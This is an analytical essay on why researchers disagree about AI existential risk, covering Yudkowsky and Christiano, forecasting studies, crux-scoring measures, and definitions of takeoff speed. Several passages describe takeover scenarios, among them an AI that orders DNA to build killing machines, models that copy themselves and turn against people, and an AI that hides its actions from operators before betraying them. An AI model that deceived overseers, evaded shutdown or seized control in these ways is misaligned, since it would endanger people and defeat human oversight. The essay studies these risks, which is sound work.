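# Takeoff speed and the other cruxes in disagreements about AI risk

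## The disagreement over AI risk and the place of takeoff speed in it

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could kill most people or permanently take away their control of the future. A few put the chance above 95%, many of their colleagues put it at about 20%, and some experienced forecasters who have read the same arguments put it at about 0.1%. People often attribute this disagreement to different beliefs about *takeoff*, the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. On this account, those who expect the transition to take days or months see little hope, and those who expect it to take years think humanity has a fair chance of coping.

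That might be right. But the same people also disagree about how hard it is to control an AI system's goals, how well governments would react, and whether a hostile AI could win. Their differences over takeoff speed could explain most of their disagreement about AI risk or rather little of it.

### What people are worried about

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Paul Christiano, who ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI and later worked at the Alignment Research Center, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that an aligned system is one "trying to do what you want it to do". Such a system can still make mistakes, and a misaligned system may be extremely competent at doing something other than what you want.

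Christiano thinks this is fairly comparable to having a bad employee, as long as one gets the numbers right. He imagines a world that has handed nearly all its mental work to machines because nothing else is as productive, with perhaps 100 billion human-level AI systems alongside 10 billion people, and AI also running most of the armies that matter. If those systems have different goals from people, people will struggle to take the work back, because they have nobody else to give it to and the systems can stop them. His default picture is a world that gradually slips out of human control while people understand less and less of it, though he also sees a good chance of an abrupt coup. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, expects something quicker. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he describes an AI that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory,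 gets someone to mix the resulting proteins, builds microscopic machines from them and kills everyone at once.

Extinction and permanent loss of control both count as an *existential catastrophe*, which Filan describes as an event that limits humanity's prospects about as drastically as extinction would. Because loss of control counts even if people survive it, two estimates of "AI risk" may be estimates of different things. For example, Christiano told Filan that the failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure is the chance of failure multiplied by the damage it would do, not the chance that everyone dies.

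Yudkowsky's greater pessimism must come from what he expects to happen, not from a higher standard for success. In *AGI Ruin* he says that he will count alignment as solved if there are any survivors at all.

The disagreement could have many sources. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, says the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Moderate differences on questions like these can produce a large difference in the overall estimate of risk. As a toy example, suppose a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong. Someone who gives each a 60% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, would put the chance of catastrophe at about 22%, while someone who gives each a 95% chance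 would put it at about 86%. They differ by 35 percentage points at each step and by 64 in the final estimate, and no single step explains the gap.

### Two gaps

Yudkowsky is the standard example of a pessimist, who thinks catastrophe from misaligned AI is the very likely default outcome. When he first met the reporter who profiled him for the New York Times in 2025 (the profile also ran in DT Next as *DoomsdAI*), he put the chance that AI would kill the reporter at 99.5%. Christiano is the standard example of a moderate, who thinks such a catastrophe is a serious risk but far from certain. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* attributes 15 of those 22 percentage points to systems that humans build. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* also treats the two men as representing the two directions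 in the field, and notes that the axis between them has no agreed name.

Both sides of this dispute are alarmed about AI, and most people outside the field would find Christiano's views hard to tell from Yudkowsky's. Christiano begins *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) by granting that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. He also grants that people may not agree about the danger until it is upon them, and that they may respond uselessly even if they do agree.

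A second gap separates both of them from people who have looked at the arguments and remain largely unconvinced. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-run threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were specialists in the threats, and others were *superforecasters*, generalists with proven records of predicting events. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, the AI specialists gave on average a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%. The participants had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

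A smaller study in 2023 deliberately chose people whose views were further apart. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the median final estimate was 20% among concerned experts and 0.12% among sceptics, this time for existential catastrophe by 2100. Sceptics in this debate are people who put the risk this century near or below 1%. Nine of the study's eleven sceptics were superforecasters.

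Neither side has earned much deference through its accuracy on other questions. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute scored 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the specialists and the superforecasters about equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. That is a reason to distrust any forecast from 2022 that depends on AI advancing slowly, but it is little evidence of whether the result will be a catastrophe.

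The concerned experts' estimate, at 20%, is close to Christiano's, so the low end of the first gap is about the same as the high end of the second. A study of concerned experts and sceptics may therefore include hardly anyone who thinks as Yudkowsky does. The gap between Yudkowsky and Christiano is about 77 percentage points, nearly four times the gap of about 20 points between the concerned experts and the sceptics. The gaps are closer in size when measured in odds, with Yudkowsky's odds some 700 times Christiano's and the concerned group's some 200 times the sceptics'. These comparisons are loose because a death, a takeover and an existential catastrophe by 2100 are different events.

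A finding about the disagreement between sceptics and concerned experts need not hold for the one between Christiano and Yudkowsky, or the reverse, because "gradual" means different things in each. 80,000 Hours reports that sceptics tend to see change as gradual, while concerned experts anticipate more abrupt shifts. Christiano is the leading gradualist in the takeoff debate, yet he thinks the wider intellectual world wildly overestimates how long AI will need to go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition. He expects this to take years, with a real chance of months, which is explosive by a sceptic's standards. The sceptics don't doubt that powerful AI is coming, since both sides of the tournament put the chance of it by 2100 at around 90%. If a belief about speed divides them from the concerned experts, it is probably a belief about how fast the world ever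 changes, and one could settle the whole argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky without addressing that belief.

### Why takeoff looked like the explanation

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes roughly this case for thinking that takeoff speed drives the first gap. If takeoff is slow, everyone can see that something enormous is happening before it becomes deadly. Developers can test systems a little weaker than the dangerous ones and learn from how they fail, and governments have time to get involved. If takeoff is fast, transformative AI arrives while most people still think it is thirty years away. Researchers must then have worked out the whole theory of alignment in advance, without having tested any of it on such a system.

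This fits Yudkowsky's view that most of the danger comes from the *first critical try*, the first time someone runs a system that could take over the world, when nobody could undo a failure. A slow takeoff doesn't remove that moment, but it allows more practice on weaker systems beforehand. That practice helps only if its lessons carry over to the more powerful system, and the two men disagree about that as well.

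A faster takeoff could also be safer in some respects, so the claim that faster is worse is open to dispute. In a slow takeoff, many companies and states compete to advance the technology, and none of them is in control. In a fast takeoff, the first developer to succeed gains control, and if it happens to be careful, it can take proper precautions without having to persuade anyone else, though few people find this very comforting.

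The argument about takeoff speed predates the one between Yudkowsky and Christiano. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on a blog. Hanson expected an AI revolution to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with decades of separate inventions building on each other and no single moment when it happened. Yudkowsky expected a leap to superintelligence in somewhere between a few hours and a few years. Christiano took up the gradualist side in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, and made it a testable prediction that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Late in 2021 he and Yudkowsky debated the question at length in online chats. Yudkowsky pointed to the evolution of humans from apes, where a modest change in the brain produced a creature that could build nuclear plants. Christiano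 replied that evolution had never been selecting apes for their use of technology, whereas AI companies select for usefulness all the time and so won't leave such large gains unexploited. Neither gave way, and in June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*. Christiano answered the same month with a list of 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, only some of them about takeoff.

The labels "slow" and "fast" made the two positions sound further apart than they were. AI forecasters took their terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who, as AI Impacts records, used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for one lasting months or years and "fast" for one lasting minutes to days. Christiano told Filan that his best guess was one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. He guessed that Yudkowsky would see a good chance of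 this taking only a month. Both estimates are moderate on Bostrom's scale. Christiano also wasn't certain of his own position, and the Astral Codex Ten essay reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

That last number fits the popular explanation less well than it seems to. If Christiano's one-third chance of a fast takeoff and his 22% chance of an AI takeover are consistent with each other, the chance he gives to an AI takeover *if* takeoff is fast can be at most 0.22 divided by 0.33, or about 66%. That maximum assumes he sees no risk in a slow takeoff, and he plainly does see some. So even if Yudkowsky fully persuaded him that takeoff will be fast, Christiano would still be more than 30 points short of 99.5%.

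This calculation supports only a tentative conclusion, because its two figures are rough and come from different years. It also counts a takeoff as "fast" whenever Christiano's prediction about world output fails. That includes many futures milder than the one Yudkowsky has in mind, and Christiano might go well above 66% if he came to expect the extreme version. Nor does the calculation show how far Yudkowsky's estimate would fall if he became convinced that takeoff would be slow. It might fall a long way or hardly move. Christiano said during the 2021 conversations that he saw the danger from misalignment as almost unrelated to takeoff speed, though he thought a fast takeoff made early preparation more useful.

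Four kinds of work are relevant to how much of the disagreement about AI risk would remain if everyone agreed about takeoff. All are attempts to find the *cruxes*, the claims on which the larger disagreement depends. Lists, such as the pair from 2022, set out one person's reasons or objections point by point, usually without weighing them against each other. Models break the argument for catastrophe into premises, often with a probability on each, so that a reader can change one and see how the overall probability changes. In forecasting studies, researchers bring together people who disagree and ask how much the answer to a specific question would change their minds. Surveys collect the views of larger numbers of researchers to find which beliefs go along with high or low estimates of the risk.

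## What makes a disagreement a crux, and how cruxes are scored

A crux is a claim such that changing your mind about it would change your mind about some larger question. Call the claim C and the larger question U, for instance whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Anyone with a view on both has, at least implicitly, three beliefs: how likely C is, how likely U is if C is true, and how likely U is if C is false. The overall estimate of U follows from them:

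P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(¬C) × P(U|¬C)

P(U|C) means the probability of U given C, and ¬C means "not C". Two people can reach different estimates of U because they give C different probabilities, or because they disagree about what C would imply about U. Their different probabilities for C help explain their different estimates of U only if at least one of them thinks U depends on C, so that this person's P(U|C) differs from their P(U|¬C).

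Either condition can hold without the other. In the 2023 study of concerned experts and sceptics, reported in full in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked how likely it was that by 2030 the US government would require AI systems to be tested before deployment. The median concerned expert said 80% and the median sceptic 10%, the widest gap between medians on any question in the study. Yet the median person in each group would have kept their estimate of the risk of catastrophe whatever the answer turned out to be.

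The participants also forecast whether anyone would find a theoretical solution to alignment by 2030 that most people who had thought carefully about it expected to work. The median forecast was 5% in both groups. The median concerned expert's estimate of catastrophe would be 2% with such a solution and about 24% without one, while the median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change. The groups therefore disagree about how much a solution would matter, but their forecasts of getting one can't explain any of the gap in their estimates of catastrophe, because those forecasts are the same.

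C can be a crux even if only one of the two people thinks U depends on it. In an illustration by Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice is 99% sure that AGI (roughly, AI as capable as people across the board) is coming, and Bob gives it 1%. Alice puts the chance of doom at 60% with or without AGI. Bob puts it at 60% with AGI and 0.4% without, which comes to 1% overall. If Bob came to share Alice's confidence in AGI, his estimate of doom would rise to about 59%, but Alice's would stay at 60% if she came to share his doubts.

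### Double cruxes

A *double crux* is a claim that could change either person's mind in a disagreement. The idea comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches it at workshops on reasoning. Two people who disagree about A look for another claim, B, that they also disagree about. The person who believes A must be ready to give it up if B turns out to be false, and the person who rejects A must be ready to accept it if B turns out to be true.

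CFAR's example is a disagreement about school uniforms. One person favours them because they make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes, and the other thinks this is wishful thinking. Suppose both agree that schools should have uniforms if they have this effect and shouldn't otherwise. They can then check whether uniforms have it, even though neither has changed their mind about uniforms.

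That is a demanding standard. In *Double Crux*, the version in CFAR's handbook, Sabien requires only that B could change either person's mind. Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, argued that double cruxes are rare on topics where reasonable people differ. A claim may be crucial to only one person, or both may accept a consideration but disagree about its strength.

A belief can also be well supported and have no crux. In an example from a comment on *Death by a Single Cut*, someone believes that their friend Albert has converted to Christianity, because Albert said so and because Beth says he told her too. Losing either report would weaken the belief but not overturn it.

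If beliefs about AI risk are like that, the answer to whether a claim is a crux will usually be no, so it is more useful to ask how much of a crux it is.

### Value of information

Rosenberg and colleagues answer that question for a single person with the *value of information*, or VOI, which measures how much the person expects the answer to C to change their belief about U. The formula is

VOI = P(C) × KL[P(U|C) ‖ P(U)] + P(¬C) × KL[P(U|¬C) ‖ P(U)]

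KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

KL(p ‖ q) is based on the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. It is the average improvement in log score from forecasting p instead of q, if p is right. The measure is logarithmic because many participants gave probabilities near zero, where a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a move from 15% to 18%.

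In their worked example, another Alice gives a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. She gives a 35% chance that AI will show the ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would put the risk of catastrophe at 28% if it did. These numbers determine what her estimate must be if it did not. The 35% of futures with such AI contribute 0.35 × 0.28 = 0.098 to her overall 0.20. The other 65% must contribute the remaining 0.102, so her estimate without such AI must be 0.102/0.65, or 15.7%. This follows from a rule Yudkowsky named in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, that the average of the beliefs you might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the belief you hold now. The study's participants gave a conditional forecast only for a positive answer, and the researchers calculated the other this way.

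In base-10 logarithms, the calculation runs:

KL(0.28 ‖ 0.20) ≈ 0.00797

KL(0.157 ‖ 0.20) ≈ 0.00267

VOI ≈ 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 ≈ 0.0045

The figure means little until we know how large it could have been. Alice's uncertainty about U has a standard measure, its *entropy*:

H(U) = −P(U) log P(U) − P(¬U) log P(¬U)

Entropy is zero for someone who is certain and highest for someone at 50%. At Alice's 20%, it is 0.2173. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of that uncertainty, so no question can have a VOI above 0.2173 for her. Her question about self-copying AI has a VOI of 0.0045, which is 2.08% of the maximum.

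The 0.0045 is also the *mutual information* of C and U, the average amount by which learning C reduces uncertainty about U. The entropy of U would be 0.2575 if Alice learned that C was true and 0.1887 if she learned that it was false. Weighted by 35% and 65%, these average 0.2128, which is 0.0045 below her present entropy, H(U). The two calculations must agree because expanding the logarithms in the VOI formula gives H(U) minus the average entropy after the answer. The H(U) term appears because Alice's possible later beliefs average out to her present one. So the percentage of maximum is the mutual information of C and U divided by the entropy of U.

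The match holds only for the average over both answers. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a related study by the same institute, mistakenly states it for a positive answer alone. A positive answer would teach Alice something but leave her *more* uncertain than before, since 28% is closer to 50% than 20% is.

Rosenberg and colleagues call a score of 2% relatively high, similar to the scores of the concerned group's best questions. VOI grows roughly with the square of the update, so moderate changes of mind get very small scores. Alice's 2% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15 between C and U.

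VOI is also necessarily low for confident people. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of Adeeb, who puts U at one in a million. If his beliefs are consistent, he can see at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever learning something that raises his estimate to 0.1%. The maximum VOI for someone at 0.1% is about 0.0034, about one-seventieth of the maximum for someone at 25%. This is why the studies report VOI as a percentage of the maximum as well as a raw score.

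An event that would shock someone can still score low if they think it almost certainly won't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues call such an event a "red flag", though some people would call it a crux, and reserve "crux" for questions that matter in expectation. A question scores zero if its answer wouldn't change the person's forecast. For example, a sceptic with the alias Eve in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data put the risk at 3% and would have left it there even after a run of costly AI-assisted cyberattacks and a breach that hurt a hundred people.

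### Value of discrimination

VOI concerns one person. To find out whether an answer would bring two people together, Rosenberg and colleagues use the *value of discrimination*, or VOD. They measure the disagreement between someone who gives U probability a and someone who gives it b as

D(a, b) = KL(a ‖ b) + KL(b ‖ a)

This is what each would gain in log score by adopting the other's view, if the other were right. It works out as the gap between the two probabilities multiplied by the gap between the logarithms of their odds. VOD is the disagreement now minus the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer to C:

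VOD = D(now) − [P(C) × D(if C) + P(¬C) × D(if ¬C)]

The two people usually disagree about P(C) as well, so the formula uses a compromise based on the geometric mean of their odds, which is the square root of the product of the two odds.

A question with positive VOD is a *convergent crux*, whose answer should leave the two people closer together. One with negative VOD is a *divergent crux*, whose answer should leave them further apart. The authors illustrate convergence with Alice and Bob again, now with different beliefs. The question is whether AI will cause "transformative" economic growth by 2030. (Elsewhere in the study, transformative growth means a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%.)

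| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of transformative growth | 1% | 44% |
| Chance of extinction with it | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of extinction without it | about 0.1% | about 0.7% |
| Overall chance of extinction | 1% | 40% |

Their disagreement is now about 0.71. If the growth arrives, both go to 90% and the disagreement disappears. If it doesn't, Bob's estimate drops almost to Alice's, leaving a disagreement of about 0.005. The compromise probability of growth is about 8%, so the expected remaining disagreement is a little under 0.005, and the VOD is 99.3% of its maximum. This is very nearly a double crux in CFAR's strict sense. Depending on the answer, Alice and Bob both end up at either a very high probability or a very low one, rather than somewhere in between.

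Learning the answer to a question can widen a disagreement when only one person's forecast depends on it. Suppose two people both give C a 50% chance. One puts U at 10% whether or not C is true. The other puts U at 20%, but would move to 35% if C were true and 5% if it were false. They are 10 points apart now. They would be 25 points apart if C were true and 5 if it were false, an average of 15. C is therefore a divergent crux in the study's terms, but it explains none of their present gap because they agree on how likely it is.

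### A crux can explain a gap and still score badly

Three quantities are easy to confuse: how informative a question is to one person, how much its answer should narrow a disagreement, and how much of the current disagreement comes from different beliefs about the question. The last, called the *explained share*, is the relevant one for deciding whether takeoff speed accounts for the disagreement about AI risk.

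Suppose Carol is 99% sure that C is true and Dan is 99% sure that it is false. This made-up pair agree about everything else, including that U has a 60% chance if C is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so Carol puts U at 59.6% and Dan puts it at 20.4%. The whole gap of 39 points comes from C, and if either of them adopted the other's view of C, they would also adopt the other's estimate of U. Yet the VOI of C is only about 0.5% of the maximum for Carol and 0.7% for Dan, because each already feels sure of the answer and expects to learn almost nothing from hearing it.

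C does have a perfect VOD, since Carol and Dan would agree completely once they knew the answer. But they may not be able to find out in time, because people may learn how fast takeoff is only by living through it. A forecasting study has to rely on earlier signs. Suppose the best sign available by 2030 has a 90% chance of appearing if C is true and a 10% chance if it is false, which is strong evidence by most standards. If it appears, Carol goes to 60.0% and Dan to 23.3%. If it doesn't, Carol goes to 56.7% and Dan to 20.0%. Either way, the gap shrinks from 39.2 points to 36.6, a reduction of about 7% (or about 13% on the logarithmic scale that VOD uses). The sign's VOI is below 0.1% of the maximum for both of them. These scores make C look like a minor issue, even though it is the only thing Carol and Dan disagree about.

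Rosenberg and colleagues blur the distinction between closing the gap and explaining it. They report that one of their best questions should close about 5% of the gap when it resolves, and elsewhere they write that any specific near-term crux could explain about 5–10% of the disagreement. The first figure doesn't support the second claim, because questions that resolve by 2030 could score low whether or not a single deeper belief explains most of the gap.

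The Forecasting Research Institute also suggests that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would bring them much closer, because if one existed they would already disagree less. The example of Alice and Bob and economic growth shows that this can't be a strict rule, but it's a reasonable suspicion. Whatever keeps Alice at 1% and Bob at 44% on a question that events will settle within a few years may be the real source of their disagreement.

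One difficulty with explained share is that it can depend on whose beliefs are used to calculate it. For the pair who disagreed about AGI, Bob's beliefs imply that their difference over AGI accounts for nearly the whole gap, while Alice's imply that it accounts for none of it. Any single figure has to combine the two results.

### What "conditional on C" means

All of these measures rely on asking people how likely U would be if C were true, and that question is ambiguous. People could estimate the effect of adding C while holding everything else fixed, or they could suppose they had learned that C happened and take into account everything this would tell them about the world.

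The two readings can give opposite answers. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, new AI regulation might reduce the risk by itself, but if the US government has passed it by 2030, this may be because AI has become alarming enough to make it act. A forecaster can therefore give a higher risk conditional on regulation without thinking that regulation is harmful. Similarly, one concerned participant said that a year of 15% growth would lower their estimate to about 25%. They took such growth to mean that very advanced AI had arrived, and thought it would be good news if humanity had survived the year, but they weren't claiming that growth makes AI safer.

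Rosenberg and colleagues believe, based on the participants' written reasons, that most of them answered in the second way, with all things considered. McCaslin and colleagues likewise did not require the links between their questions to be causal. VOI and VOD need all-things-considered answers because the arithmetic that turned Alice's 28% into 15.7% is valid only for ordinary conditional probabilities. If she had given the effect of C with everything else fixed, both the 15.7% and her score would be wrong.

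The same ambiguity affects the question of how likely catastrophe is if takeoff is fast. One person might say 80% because speed leaves no time to correct mistakes. Another might say 80% because a fast takeoff would show that powerful AI comes from a few simple insights, and they think alignment would be very hard in that case. The first person should expect a large benefit from slowing AI down, while the second might expect hardly any.

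## Economic takeoff speed and sharp capability gains as separate beliefs

The question is also ambiguous because people use "takeoff" for several different beliefs. They may mean how quickly AI will speed up economic growth, how long AI will take to go from doing some mental work to doing all of it, whether progress will feed on itself once AI does AI research, or whether abilities will jump too fast for alignment to keep up. Someone can expect a fast takeoff in one of these senses without expecting it in the others. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen wishes AI safety debates relied less on "fast" and "slow" takeoff, because he finds the concepts unclear and people define them differently.

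### Economic takeoff speed

*Economic takeoff speed* is how quickly AI increases the growth rate of world output. Christiano calls takeoff slow if a four-year doubling of output comes before the first one-year doubling. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. Christiano treats output as an indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones. He expects AI that can produce 50% annual growth to arrive years before AI that can produce 100%.

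A slow takeoff in this sense is still explosive. Christiano has modelled AI progress with the equation dx/dt = x², whose solution is the hyperbola x = 1/(T − t). On this curve each doubling takes half as long as the one before. An eight-year doubling is followed by doublings of four years, two years, one year and so on, and x rises without any jumps until it becomes infinite four years after the four-year doubling ends.

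Yudkowsky rejects the prediction for reasons that concern the economy as much as AI. In an annotated chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he said he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies, with no period of spectacular growth first. He pointed out that people can already design a vaccine in a day and then spend months getting it approved, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes little. He argued that world output will stay on trend until some AI is capable enough to get around the institutions that keep it there.

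A four-year doubling happens only if AI becomes capable of producing that growth, people let it do so, and four years pass before something far more powerful arrives. The same person can therefore give different probabilities of a fast takeoff depending on the definition. One participant in the online debate put the chance at 70% in the intuitive sense and 85% by Christiano's test.

Perfectly steady technical progress can also fail the test. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that if AI starts as a small part of the economy and grows much faster than the rest, it may barely affect total output until it is about to dominate it. A commenter replied with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, human output stays constant, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human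 output. Extending the model to other growth rates gives these results:

| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth in world output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 200% of human output | 2.85-fold |
| 3-fold | 100% of human output | 1.98-fold |
| 4-fold | 50% of human output | 1.50-fold |

Takeoff is slow in the top row, just misses being slow in the middle row, and is clearly fast in the bottom row, even though AI output grows at a constant rate within each row. In this model, the test only shows whether AI output grows less than about threefold a year, not whether progress came in jumps.

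In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, also prefers to define takeoff by AI's effects on the world. She suggests asking, once AI can do all of scientists' intellectual work, how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would happen in each calendar year. She suspects that many people who aren't worried about AI expect human-level AI very soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the physical world. Her impression fits the sceptics' tendency to see change as gradual.

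### Davidson's measure of ability

In a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured takeoff by the tasks AI could do, whether or not anyone used it for those tasks. His takeoff begins when AI could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and ends when it could readily perform all of them.

Davidson's model treats progress as growth in *effective compute*, the computing power used to train a system, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. His best guess was that AI able to do every task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. He expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and perhaps a hundredfold. Takeoff would last 5.7 years at the lower rate and two years at the higher one.

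Assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100, Davidson gave a 25% chance that takeoff would last less than a year, 50% less than three years and 80% less than ten. Even with no discontinuities, he gave about a 15% chance that it would last less than a year. When he instead counted from AI that can do 20% of *AI research* to AI that can do all of it, the chance of a takeoff under a year fell from 25% to 10%.

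Davidson expected AI's ability and its economic impact to grow at different speeds. If developers manage to align AI, he thought its use would take about ten years to grow from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, because of regulation, caution and resistance from workers, while the corresponding gain in ability would take about three. If they fail to align it, the impact could come faster than the gain in ability, because AI systems that had decided to seize control wouldn't wait for permission. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when it first became able to disempower humanity.

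### Intelligence explosion

An *intelligence explosion* is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that happens because AI systems do the research that improves AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains how it could begin. A coding assistant does perhaps 1% of the work of creating the next AI, a better one does 5% or 50%, and an AI that matches people at every task does all of it.

A rough formula shows why most of the acceleration comes late, even if the share of research that AI does rises steadily. If AI instantly does a fraction f of the research and people move to the rest, research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. That is 1.25 times as fast at 20% automation and 1.67 times at 40%, close to Davidson's estimates of 1.3 and 1.8. At 90% it is ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times.

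The loop could also die out. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so progress keeps accelerating only if research capacity grows fast enough to compensate. Scarce computing power could limit the loop too, since AI researchers need chips for their experiments. But the loop doesn't require a jump in capabilities. In Davidson's model, it shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, while effective compute grows continuously throughout.

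### Sharp capability generalisation

Soares described a different possibility in a 2022 post about what he called the "sharp left turn". *Sharp capability generalisation* is a sudden gain in ability across many domains at once, with which the methods for aligning the system don't keep up. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers train a system on a wide range of tasks. At first it can get by with separate tricks for each.
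2. As the tasks become harder and more varied, general methods such as planning and building an accurate picture of the world work better than separate tricks. A system that acquires them improves at many things at once, including things nobody trained it to do.
3. The world corrects errors in these methods. A system with false beliefs about chemistry will fail at chemistry whatever it is trying to achieve.
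4. The world doesn't correct a system's goals in the same way. Many different goals produce the same good behaviour on the training tasks, and a system with the wrong one can pursue it just as effectively.
5. A much more capable system has options that never came up in training. Goals that used to recommend the same actions now recommend different ones, and few of them recommend what the developers wanted.

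The system's abilities therefore carry over to the new situations, but its good behaviour doesn't. If the gain is sudden, the developers discover this only when the system is already too capable for them to correct. The usual precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and for a long time their desires served that end well enough. But people with the same brains later invented contraception, which let them satisfy those desires without having children.

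The AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen defends the claim about goals without relying on evolution. A complicated set of training situations contains many proxies, which are signals that correlate with the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. Most ways of extending what the system learned to new situations are bad, so he expects it to end up with a bad one unless the training method happens to favour good ones. He concedes that abilities haven't generalised very well so far, but thinks that when they do, it will be because the system has found patterns in the world and ways of reasoning that work far beyond its training.

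Critics of the evolutionary precedent reply that evolution and AI training shape minds differently. Evolution could only adjust genes, which build a brain that then does its own learning. People also pass on what they learn through culture, so human ability could grow in ways that evolution barely controlled. AI developers train the network that does the thinking and can retrain it whenever they dislike what it does. Larsen accepts that the two processes generalise differently but thinks this doesn't affect his argument, which requires only that there be many misleading proxies and no special tendency towards the right goal. I think the objection is stronger against the claim that capability gains will be sudden than against the claim about goals, because culture helps explain why human ability grew so much faster than human brains changed.

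Another objection is that alignment may generalise too. Understanding the world includes understanding what people want, so a system that gets better at the first should also get better at understanding its instructions. Pessimists answer that a system can know what people want without wanting it. That is true, but developers may be able to train a system to act on its understanding, in which case better understanding would help.

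The argument also depends on the gain being sudden, and the steps about goals don't establish that. If general methods arrive a little at a time, each small gain exposes a small failure, which developers can study and perhaps fix. Christiano argued that companies, unlike evolution, select for usefulness. Yudkowsky replied in Yudkowsky and Christiano that evolution found a small design change that opened up many new domains, so such changes must exist for AI developers to find. He granted that present training methods follow a somewhat more gradual path than evolution did.

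An AI's behaviour can change suddenly even if its ability grows gradually. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators. It has good reason to behave well, because they would catch it misbehaving. An AI that can hide everything has no such reason, though it may be only slightly more capable. Someone who expects gradual gains in ability can therefore still expect an abrupt betrayal.

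### How speed and sharpness combine

Economic takeoff speed depends heavily on adoption, regulation and how quickly people can build factories and robots, while the sharpness of capability gains depends on how AI systems learn. Either can vary without the other, which gives four combinations of fast or slow takeoff with sharp or gradual gains.

Suppose that takeoff is economically slow and abilities grow gradually. AI takes over accounting, then logistics, then most laboratory work, and world output doubles between 2032 and 2036. Each generation of models is a little better than the last, and when a model deceives its testers, it is clumsy enough that they notice and change the training. A moderate would be most hopeful in this case, although it also fits Christiano's scenario in which humans slowly lose control of the world. A pessimist would be somewhat less gloomy than usual, depending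 on how well lessons from weak systems apply to stronger ones.

The same four-year doubling could instead come from systems that are excellent at the tasks they trained on and mediocre at everything else. In this scenario, a company tries a new training method in 2037, and within weeks its model is better than people at almost everything, including hacking and persuasion, which it wasn't trained to do. This takeoff is still slow by Christiano's test. That would reassure a pessimist very little, because developers spent those years practising on the wrong kind of system. A moderate would also raise their estimate of the risk, but might expect governments that already take AI seriously and years of building AI-based defences to help somewhat.

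In a third scenario, AI abilities grow gradually but economic growth stays near 4%, because hospitals, utilities and ministries take years to adopt each system. By the time AI can do all mental work, it can also design the robots and factories it had lacked, and output doubles within a year. The takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, yet researchers inside the companies saw every step. A moderate would think the technical problem about as hard as in the first scenario but would worry more about governments, which had little warning. A pessimist would expect the companies to waste the practice they got, but would have no reason to think alignment is harder just because growth had stayed steady.

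Yudkowsky expects a fast economic takeoff with a sharp capability gain. In his scenario, the economy still looks ordinary when a laboratory's newest model turns out to be far more capable than the one before, and within days the model has copied itself elsewhere and begun to act against people. A pessimist thinks catastrophe is almost certain in this case, and a moderate would also put the probability of catastrophe highest here.

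Inferring the risk from economic speed alone can be misleading, as the second and third worlds show. A four-year doubling would reassure people in the second world despite the great danger they are in, while the lack of one would alarm people in the third even though developers there had the chance to practise.

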